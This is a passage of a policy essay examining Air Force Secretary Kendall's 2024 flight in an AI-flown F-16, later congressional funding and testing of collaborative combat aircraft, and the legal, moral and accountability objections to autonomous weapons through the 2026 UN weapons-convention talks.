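Fearon's other method, tying hands, is more promising. Six days after the flight, Kendall said that people remain responsible for creating, testing and using these machines, and that "we have to figure out how to hold those people accountable", according to Defense One. Officials' approval of a weapon would mean more if they could lose their jobs or face prosecution when it attacked the wrong people, at least for as long as someone could still punish them. But Kendall hadn't worked out how to hold them accountable, and he was out of office eight months later.

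The remark itself was a weak signal because it committed Kendall to nothing: he couldn't approve an autonomous weapon. It did expose him to some political criticism, since arms-control advocates were bound to object, and they did. That he made the remark anyway is some evidence that he meant it, though not that he was right.

### Two earlier flights

Other leaders have flown in aircraft that people doubted. In 2012, some pilots of the F-22, the Air Force's most advanced fighter, were having symptoms resembling oxygen shortage, and nobody knew why. That April, General Mike Hostage, the head of Air Combat Command, said he would learn to fly the F-22 himself. He thought it unfair to ask his pilots to take a risk he wouldn't.

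Hostage's decision to fly the F-22 was a more convincing signal than Kendall's ride. The F-22 has one seat, so Hostage would have no safety pilot, and he would breathe from the same system as the people he was trying to reassure. But his flying couldn't identify the fault, because the symptoms were unpredictable and he could fly many times without having them. That summer the Air Force blamed a valve in the pilots' pressure vests and a filter that restricted their air supply, problems investigators had found by examining the equipment.

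The Boeing 737 MAX case is closer to Kendall's because it involved software. Airlines around the world had stopped flying the MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, automatic flight controls had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Steve Dickson, a former airline pilot who ran the Federal Aviation Administration, promised not to approve the MAX's return until he had flown it himself. He flew it in September 2020, and the agency lifted its ban seven weeks later.

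Dickson's flight was fairly good evidence that he trusted the repaired aircraft, since passengers would face the same danger he had. The case for the repair rested on redesigned software and months of testing. One flight also couldn't reveal faults that nobody was looking for. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because the bolts securing it were missing.

Hostage and Dickson both put themselves in the position of the people they were asking to trust an aircraft. Kendall did the same for pilots who might have to fly near an AI-controlled jet, but not for people who might be near its targets.

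### Senators and the money

Kendall had a good reason to bring up the ride at the Senate hearing on 9 April 2024. He told Senator Susan Collins that an F-35 or an F-15EX cost about $100 million and that the planned next-generation fighter would cost more than $300 million, according to FLYING. CCAs were his answer to those costs, but they depended on software that few senators could judge. His willingness to let that software fly him was a sign of confidence they could easily understand, but it was a poor substitute for the programme's secret scores, which members of the defence subcommittee could presumably have asked to see.

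The Air Force seems to have requested $557.1 million for CCAs in 2025, the figure given by the Congressional Research Service, rather than the $559 million often reported in the news. *House appropriators want to slightly trim CCA dollars while touting program's success* (Montalbano, 2024) uses the $559 million figure, but it also reports that a proposed cut of $25.7 million would leave $531.4 million, which implies a request of $557.1 million.

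That cut was one of Congress's first actions on the request after the ride. The House defence appropriations subcommittee included it in a draft bill that Montalbano reported on 12 June, less than six weeks after Kendall flew. The cut was small, and the subcommittee praised the programme, but if the ride was meant to protect the whole request, it hadn't worked on the subcommittee.

The Senate Appropriations Committee probably wanted to move CCA funding out of the next-generation fighter's budget line and into its own, without increasing it. The Congressional Research Service was describing the move that way by November 2025. In January it had reported that the committee wanted to cut $557.1 million from the fighter, whose contract the Air Force had paused, and give it to CCAs, which sounds like a doubling of the money. The November description is more likely to be right because $557.1 million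 is exactly what the Air Force had originally requested for CCAs.

Congress eventually provided $711.7 million for 2025, about 28% more than the request. A separate budget act added $678 million, which the Air Force counted towards 2026, for a total of $804.4 million that year. In the budget Kendall defended, the Air Force had forecast only $494.9 million for 2026.

Congress became more generous after the ride, but other factors explain this better. By the time these laws passed in 2025, Kendall had left office, a new president and Congress had taken over, and the two contractors were building aircraft. Concern about China also persisted. No member of Congress seems to have cited the ride as a reason for a vote, and there is no similar programme without such a ride to compare it with.

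### Contractors and the armed jets

Anduril and General Atomics had even less need of a signal, because the Air Force had picked them to build test aircraft the month before, and a contract is better evidence of a buyer's intentions than a ride. The ride may have meant more to companies that hadn't been picked, because they could still compete for production and for later versions of the CCA. One of them, Lockheed Martin, may have been trying to send the Air Force a signal too when it put out a press release the day after the flight about its part in hosting Kendall and its software's role in "autonomous flight with human oversight".

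The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) have begun flying since Kendall's ride. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. By September 2026 the YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35s, but *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reported that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teamwork between crewed and uncrewed jets. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the Air Force was also preparing that month to bring CCAs to a large exercise for the first time.

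*YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the Anduril and General Atomics jets have both now fired a real missile, the radar-guided AIM-120, and that the Air Force has ordered both jets into production. Anduril's jet fired first, in June or July 2026. General Atomics' shot, which the Air Force publicised at the end of November, was the first from a CCA's internal weapons bay. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was fired at a digital target rather than a real aircraft. The next step is a validation event in December, according to *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

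None of this means that the Air Force has let AI decide to fire. According to the Air Force release that Rogoway quotes, the service flew the jet with inert missiles before the November shot, partly to check that the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely. This suggests that a person also ordered the real launch, though the release doesn't say so outright. The Air Force has made good progress towards the armed, uncrewed jets that Kendall predicted "by about 2030", but its public demonstrations are still well short of what he said he would trust AI to do.

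The AI-flown F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida continue the X-62A's work more directly. They are part of VENOM, a project that converts ordinary F-16s so that AI can fly them. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that one of them was flying under the control of an AI agent, and a photograph shows testing in June. A pilot sits in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. The modification does not change the jet's core software, so the Air Force could in principle convert many more aircraft.

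DARPA describes these flights as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the pilot monitors how the AI flies the aircraft and operates its sensors, not that a person supervises weapons. DARPA's announcement doesn't mention the AI making any decision about firing.

Kendall's ride can't have caused the Air Force to start VENOM, which uses the same kind of software, or to choose its CCA builders, because it made both decisions before he flew. It had requested nearly $50 million for VENOM in the 2024 budget, and the first three F-16s arrived at Eglin on 1 April 2024, a month before the ride. Nobody has shown that the ride sped up the work.

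### The public and China

The ride got attention. Newspapers and websites across the country ran the Associated Press story, which they would hardly have done for a test flight with only test pilots aboard. But the story also included Kendall's remark about weapons and the objections to it, which the Air Force might not have wanted publicized. No poll seems to have measured whether the story made anyone more confident in the technology.

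"There's just one reason" Kendall took the flight, Grant wrote, and it was to deter China. Her evidence was thin. She quoted his statement to the Senate that the United States faced a competitor with greater purchasing power, but he said that in a budget hearing, and it explains why he wanted CCAs better than why he wanted to ride in an F-16. He did say after landing that air forces without this technology would "fall victim" to those that had it, which could have been a warning to China or an argument for his budget.

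The ride had an obvious weakness as a deterrent. Chinese planners would want to know how well the agents fought, which the Air Force kept secret, and how soon the United States could build large numbers of aircraft to carry them, which a passenger couldn't demonstrate. The ride also didn't reveal that AI was flying a real jet, because the Air Force had announced the 2023 dogfights two weeks earlier. In Fearon's terms, a production line is a much better signal because it costs billions and produces something an enemy has to plan for. There is no public evidence that China changed any plan because of the ride.

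### Do airmen trust it now?

Pilots had the most reason to care about Kendall's flight, because the Air Force wants them to fly close to CCAs and he had taken the same risk of collision. Copp reported that the test pilots at Edwards knew they might be training their replacements, but wouldn't want to face an enemy with AI-controlled aircraft if the United States had none.

Pilots were also the audience least likely to be impressed. They understand what a safety pilot does, and Kendall had never been a pilot. Test pilots had been taking the same risk since December 2022, when people knew less about how the agents would behave in a real jet. The pilot of the opposing F-16 took it that day too, though he had no agent to demonstrate. These pilots' opinions would be worth more than Kendall's to a fighter pilot deciding whether to trust the software.

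Reporting from September 2026 suggests that trust is still a problem. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), published in Defense One, says that the Air Force's plans depend on whether airmen will trust AI, and that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) cites an expert who said the Air Force must build trust in AI. Both articles concern AI in the Air Force broadly, so they don't show that pilots distrust CCAs in particular.

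Senior people haven't given airmen a consistent message either. In May, Vice President JD Vance warned Air Force Academy graduates not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). In June, a Task & Purpose headline summarized commanders' position as *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (2026). A young officer who took both messages seriously would be slow to adopt Kendall's view of weapons, regardless of what the officer thought of AI's flying.

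Kendall no longer talks as though a demonstration is enough. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said at the July 2026 roundtable (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). He recommended simulations and exercises, which is probably right, because a pilot who has flown 50 practice missions with a CCA has seen it do well and badly, and knows when to be careful. VENOM may also help, since one of its purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service, is to teach pilots how autonomous software behaves.

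Airmen might trust AI even less if Kendall had stayed on the ground. Finding out would have required asking pilots about their trust in AI before and after the ride and comparing those who had heard about the ride with those who hadn't, which nobody appears to have done.

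## What do arms-control advocates object to, and what are the replies?

Copp reported "a lot of opposition" to letting AI decide whether to launch weapons, but she didn't name anyone who had objected to Kendall's flight or to his remark about it. She quoted only one critic, the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose statement was a general warning about autonomous weapons.

The quotation in Copp's Associated Press report probably came from the ICRC's website, where *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, by ICRC policy adviser Neil Davison, mentions concerns over "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". The Associated Press version changes one small word and drops "humanitarian" from another phrase, but the texts otherwise match. It is unclear when Davison wrote the article, but if Copp was quoting it, it was online before Kendall's flight became news.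 The article doesn't mention Kendall or fighter jets.

No statement from Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch or Public Citizen naming Kendall or the flight seems to have surfaced, though one may well exist. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Urged to Just Say No to AI-Powered Killer Robots* reports a letter, led by the watchdog group Public Citizen, that asked officials to make clear that the Pentagon's Replicator programme for autonomous systems would not involve autonomous weapons. But Replicator was a separate programme. When Kendall talked about law and responsibility, he was mostly answering interviewers, and there is no sign that he was replying to particular critics.

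### A machine should not decide who dies

Better software would resolve many complaints about autonomous weapons, but not the moral one. Davison writes that moral agency guides people even in war, and that weapons which pick their own targets weaken or remove it. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, opposes such weapons because they act on data that "reduces people to objects". Larson (2026) reports in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called it "morally repugnant" for a machine to take a life without human control.

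The argument has three steps. Killing someone is acceptable only if a person has judged that this particular human being may be killed. Software can't make that judgment, because it only compares sensor readings with a stored description of a target. Whoever switched the weapon on can't have made it either, because they didn't know whom it would kill.

The first step is easy to doubt. A submarine crew that torpedoes a warship doesn't judge each sailor on board, and neither does an artillery crew firing at a map reference. A defender of the argument can reply that both crews chose a particular target at a particular moment. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, because a commander who sends an AI to attack warships in a small patch of sea for an hour knows nearly as much about who will die as the submarine crew.

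The ICRC's texts also describe the problem in two ways. Davison writes of giving up decisions to software, whereas the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that a human always makes "the decision to launch the weapon, and to carry out the attack". The two descriptions are consistent if the second is a point about law. The law treats the person who activates the weapon as having decided on every strike that follows, and the moral objection is that this person decided without knowing whom the weapon would hit. If the ICRC is right about the law, the legal decision remains with the commander who sent the AI, even when the AI fires the missile.

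The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) also ties the moral question to "the dictates of the public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war meant to protect people where no specific rule does. This gives the objection some connection to existing law, but also makes it depend partly on public opinion, which could change if such weapons turned out to kill fewer bystanders.

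Kendall comes closest to replying in his book, where he asks why anyone would prefer that humans kill and die in war if machines could do it for them. Suppose pilots wrongly kill ten civilians in every 1,000 strikes and an AI wrongly kills five. Anyone who thinks a machine must never make the choice still has to prefer the pilots, even though five more civilians die. Some people would accept that, but it is a lot to accept, and the ICRC doesn't rest its whole case on the moral argument.

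### Software cannot make the judgments that the law requires

Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most here. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

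According to the ICRC, people have to make these judgments about the circumstances of each attack. A pilot who bombs a truck can look at that truck and the street around it, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know which truck it will hit, or exactly where or when. The commander therefore has to judge every possible strike beforehand, across the whole area and time in which the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits that keep the number of possible outcomes small.

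The difficulty is greatest with people, because their legal status often depends on things a sensor can't detect. In an ICRC example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he does it for personal gain, the law still protects him from attack, but if he does it to help the enemy, he loses that protection during the theft. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it and fire.

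Objects can be just as ambiguous. Fighter jets, tanks and warships are military objectives "by nature", so their status seldom changes. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a military objective only during that use. Proportionality adds another problem, because a target's military value changes with the rest of the battle. Destroying a radar may bring a large military advantage on the morning of an air raid and very little the next day, so the amount of civilian harm the law allows also changes, even though the radar looks the same.

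Kendall didn't think applying the law was the hard part. "I think we know how to impose them on our systems," he said of the rules in July 2024, according to Breaking Defense, but he didn't explain how. He had sounded less sure two months earlier, six days after his flight, when Defense One reported him as saying that the Pentagon would follow the laws of armed conflict but that the United States still had to work out how to apply them to automated machines. Because Defense One paraphrased him, and he went on to talk about accountability, his view may have changed less than it appears.

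On that earlier occasion, Kendall also promised that the Pentagon would try very hard to implement the rules, but admitted, "We won't always be perfect about that." He conceded little by saying so, because the law doesn't require pilots to be perfect either, and a reasonable mistake isn't automatically a violation.

His description of the standard was more questionable. He said automated weapons must not cause more collateral damage "than necessary", which covers only part of the law. If the only way to destroy a truck is to bring down a block of flats, the attack may cause no more harm than necessary and still be illegal, because that harm is excessive for destroying one truck. Programming a weapon to choose the smallest bomb that will work is fairly easy, but the ICRC thinks software can't decide whether destroying the truck justifies the harm.

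A better reply is that people can make the judgment in advance and build it into the weapon's limits, such as a ban on dropping anything within 500 metres of a building. The ICRC partly accepts this, since it would allow some autonomous weapons under strict limits. The remaining disagreement is about how wide those limits can be before the commander is no longer really judging anything.

The ICRC also objects to weapons whose users can't understand, predict or explain what they will do. It compares using one to "blind firing" and considers such weapons indiscriminate by nature, which would make them illegal already. It worries most about software that keeps learning after activation, but it is wary of machine learning in general. Colonel Valpiani said nobody fully understood how the agents that Kendall flew with reached their outputs, but the ICRC's definition leaves out software that only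 steers an aircraft or locks onto a target someone has already chosen. Its objection would apply to an AI that picked the targets.

Enough realistic testing might let a commander predict a weapon's behaviour without being able to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence of what it did. The ICRC wants commanders to be able to both predict and explain a weapon's behaviour, so a neural network with an excellent record might still not meet its standard. That standard seems too strict if the record comes from conditions like those of the mission. It seems about right if the conditions differ, because without an explanation nobody can tell how the weapon will behave in new ones.

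### Nobody can fairly answer for its mistakes

If a pilot bombs a civilian bus, investigators can question the pilot and the officer who gave the order. Davison asks who would explain why an autonomous weapon hit the bus and doubts whether existing law could hold anyone responsible.

Kendall took this objection more seriously than the others. Defense One reported that in December 2023 he dismissed the idea of a "rogue robot" that shoots everything in sight, but also said that you enforce laws "against people", not machines. He thought the challenge was "not to somehow limit what we can do with AI", but to find a way to hold people accountable for what it did.

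In May 2024, after his flight, Kendall again said that people were responsible for the machines they created, tested and used, and that the country still had to work out how to hold them accountable. In a July interview with Breaking Defense, he said the problem wasn't the rules but "who do you hold accountable". He asked whether it should be the weapon's user, its designer, its tester or somebody in the chain of command, but didn't choose. "I think there needs to be a discussion about the mechanism," he said.

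Over those eight months, Kendall went from saying that people must answer for the AI to asking which people must. He was honest to ask, but in doing so he conceded a good deal to the critics. In December he had offered accountability as the alternative to limiting AI, and accountability that doesn't yet exist is a poor reason to do without limits.

Naming a responsible person on a form does not solve the problem, because criminal liability normally requires that someone intended the harm or was reckless about it, and there may be no such person. Suppose officials approve an AI knowing that it attacks the wrong vehicle once in every 1,000 strikes, and the Air Force uses it for 5,000 strikes. They should expect about five wrong attacks. When one of these hits a bus, the commander may have chosen the area properly, the testers may have reported the error rate accurately, and the designers may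 have met their specification.

The Air Force also knows that some of its pilots will make mistakes, but after a pilot's mistake, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and whether a careful person would have fired. After a mistake by the AI, they are mostly limited to asking whether the original approval was sensible.

Assigning people duties in advance could close much of this gap. The commander could answer for the area and hours of operation, the testing official for the accuracy of the error rate, and the maker for hidden defects. Kendall later took a step in this direction by proposing in his book that a designated official certify compliance with the law. Some accidents would still be nobody's fault, as in war without AI, but a government can compensate victims without convicting anyone.

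The objection is probably too strong if it means that nobody could ever be responsible. It is right that when Kendall said he would trust AI with launches, nobody had settled who would be responsible. There is also a risk of wrongly blaming the operator, who is the easiest person to find but may have had the least influence over how the AI chose its target.

### Supervision too fast for a person is supervision in name only

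Kendall promised constant human oversight but also said that a person who tried to intervene would lose, which is close to the critics' own objection. Davison warns that autonomous weapons can speed up the use of force "beyond human control", and former ICRC president Peter Maurer warned that there might be no time to switch one off.

If an AI fires one second after identifying a target, and the pilot supervising it needs three seconds to notice a mistake and press a button, the pilot can't prevent the first wrong shot. But the pilot can prevent a second if the aircraft needs 20 seconds to line it up. This supervision has some value because it limits the harm from a mistake, but most people wouldn't consider it human oversight of each use of a weapon.

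The ICRC's legal argument is a stronger challenge to Kendall's case for speed. The rule on precautions requires attackers to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. In the ICRC's view, an attacker can't escape this duty by choosing a weapon that is too fast to stop. If a slower weapon is also feasible and would let someone intervene to spare civilians, the law may require its use.

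The words "may" and "feasible" give Kendall some grounds for a reply. Feasibility depends on military as well as humanitarian considerations, so an air force could argue that waiting three seconds would mean losing the aircraft. That might be true in a close fight with another jet, but the argument is much less persuasive when the target can't shoot back.

The other reply is that a commander can exercise human control before launch by setting limits on the weapon, as the Pentagon's directive allows. The ICRC's proposals also rely on such limits. It wants people to be able to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", and where they can't, it would require a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon. But promised oversight means little if the limits are wide and the supervisor can't keep up, and Kendall never said how wide he would let them be.

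### A fighter at sea and a truck in a town

These objections apply more strongly to an AI-flown aircraft that is allowed to bomb trucks carrying enemy soldiers through a town than to a CCA that is allowed to shoot down one type of enemy fighter over open sea for an hour, after the commander has warned airlines to stay away.

The legal objection is weak at sea. A fighter jet is a military objective by nature, it looks unlike an airliner, and its wreckage is unlikely to hit civilians. Problems could still arise if a neutral country flies the same type of jet or an airliner strays into the area. But if the AI can reliably recognise that type of fighter, difficult legal questions will seldom arise.

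In the town, reliable recognition isn't enough. Suppose there are 200 trucks of the same model and ten are carrying soldiers. An AI that identified the model perfectly still couldn't tell those ten from the other 190. The ICRC similarly warns about trucks that soldiers have repurposed, because civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. Even if the AI found the right ten, it would have to weigh each attack against the harm to people on the pavement, and a truck that was carrying soldiers when the commander activated the weapon might be carrying a family when the bomb fell. If the target were a tank, the AI could identify it as military by its model, but it would still have to consider the people nearby.

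The moral objection applies both on land and at sea, because the soldiers in a truck and the pilot of a jet are all human. The ICRC is more troubled by weapons that target people directly than by those that target military equipment with people inside. That distinction is useful in a treaty but morally a bit weak, because the pilot will die either way and probably won't care that the software was aiming at the aeroplane. The objection disappears at sea only if the enemy jet is uncrewed, which would also fit Kendall's argument for having machines fight machines.

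Responsibility is also a problem in both cases. If the CCA shoots down an airliner, somebody will have to explain why. At sea, it is easier to say what the commander should have done, such as checking flight routes and issuing warnings, so investigators would have more to examine. In the town, the commander would have had to foresee what 200 trucks might be doing.

The objection about supervision is also strongest in the town, for a different reason. At sea, an enemy fighter can fire back within seconds and may be jamming the radio, so waiting for permission is a real military disadvantage. A truck in a town is unlikely to shoot down the aircraft above it. Nearby air defences might, and the truck might drive away, but there is usually more time to ask a person. The case for letting the AI decide therefore gets weaker as the decision gets harder.

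Someone could therefore consistently accept Kendall's remark as it applies to launching missiles at fighters and reject it for bombing towns. Kendall didn't make that distinction, at least as Copp reported the remark. The moral and responsibility objections still apply to air combat, so this doesn't fully vindicate him there.

### What the ICRC and the campaigners want

The ICRC is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, as Laurent Gisel, who leads its work on arms, told reporters in August 2026. It wants a treaty that bans two kinds:

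- unpredictable weapons, whose users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects;
- anti-personnel weapons, which attack human beings directly.

The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only targets that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It would also limit how long and over how large an area they could operate, and how many times they could strike. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time, as far as feasible.

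Attacking the truck in the town would clearly break these rules. Attacking the fighter over the sea might not, provided the limits were tight and the people using the CCA could predict how it chose its targets. The second condition is hard to meet with software that learned by trial and error. Still, the ICRC and Kendall are closer on air combat than the Associated Press story made them look.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants a treaty that preserves dignity and ensures "meaningful human control". Kendall used the same phrase for American policy in July 2024, though he and the coalition can hardly mean the same thing by it. Human Rights Watch, a member, has also called for a binding treaty and for regulation of military AI generally, according to Common Dreams. The letter that Public Citizen led went further than the ICRC, urging the Pentagon to declare that it opposes developing and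 deploying autonomous weapons at all.

Kendall's main reply to all such proposals is that nobody could check whether a country was obeying them, because the last step from human to automatic firing is so small. The ICRC's best answer is that states banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had fielded them, and the ban worked. A treaty can also save lives without perfect obedience. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines came late, and some military powers never gave the weapons up, but the number of victims has fallen greatly since.

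A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than one on mines. A mine stays in the ground as evidence, and anyone who digs it up can see how it works. After an air strike, the wreckage probably won't show whether a person or a program chose the target. A government accused of breaking the treaty could say that a pilot had approved the shot, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. Kendall has a good point about verification, but it is more an argument against relying on a treaty for security than against having one, since governments that intended to obey would still get clearer rules than they have now.

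### The UN talks in 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on governments to agree on binding rules by 2026. They repeated the call in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans. Larson reported that, according to experts, nobody had yet confirmed a case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, though Gisel said autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield.

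The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating a binding protocol. Most governments seem to have liked the idea, although the counts vary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a mid-conference count, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes those 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the campaign's figure of 130 countries supporting a binding instrument. That figure must include countries outside the convention, which has only 128 members.

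A majority wasn't enough, because the convention works by consensus and any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around the important parts of the proposal to mark them as still in dispute. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still called on members to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

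Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules, so his account isn't neutral. In his headline he blames both the United States and Russia, but the last objections he describes were Russia's. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, and Løvold says both countries had been gradually weakening the text. More than one American administration has held this position. In July 2024, when Kendall was still in office, Breaking Defense reported that the Biden administration was promoting norms for responsible military AI among its allies and had little faith in binding arms control with its adversaries.

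The conference eventually agreed to two more years of talks. A group of government experts is to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later, at the UN Security Council, Spoljaric again called for keeping the conduct of war within the limits of human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

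The campaigners' complaint seems fair. The experts may write something useful, but Russia or the United States can still stop it from becoming binding, and nothing in Geneva suggests that either has changed its mind. Løvold concludes that governments serious about the problem will have to negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this with the 1997 mine ban, which they negotiated outside the convention after its own rules on mines had disappointed them. They finished quickly because they didn't need everyone's consent, but the United States never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might shape what other countries buy and how they fight, but it wouldn't bind the US Air Force.
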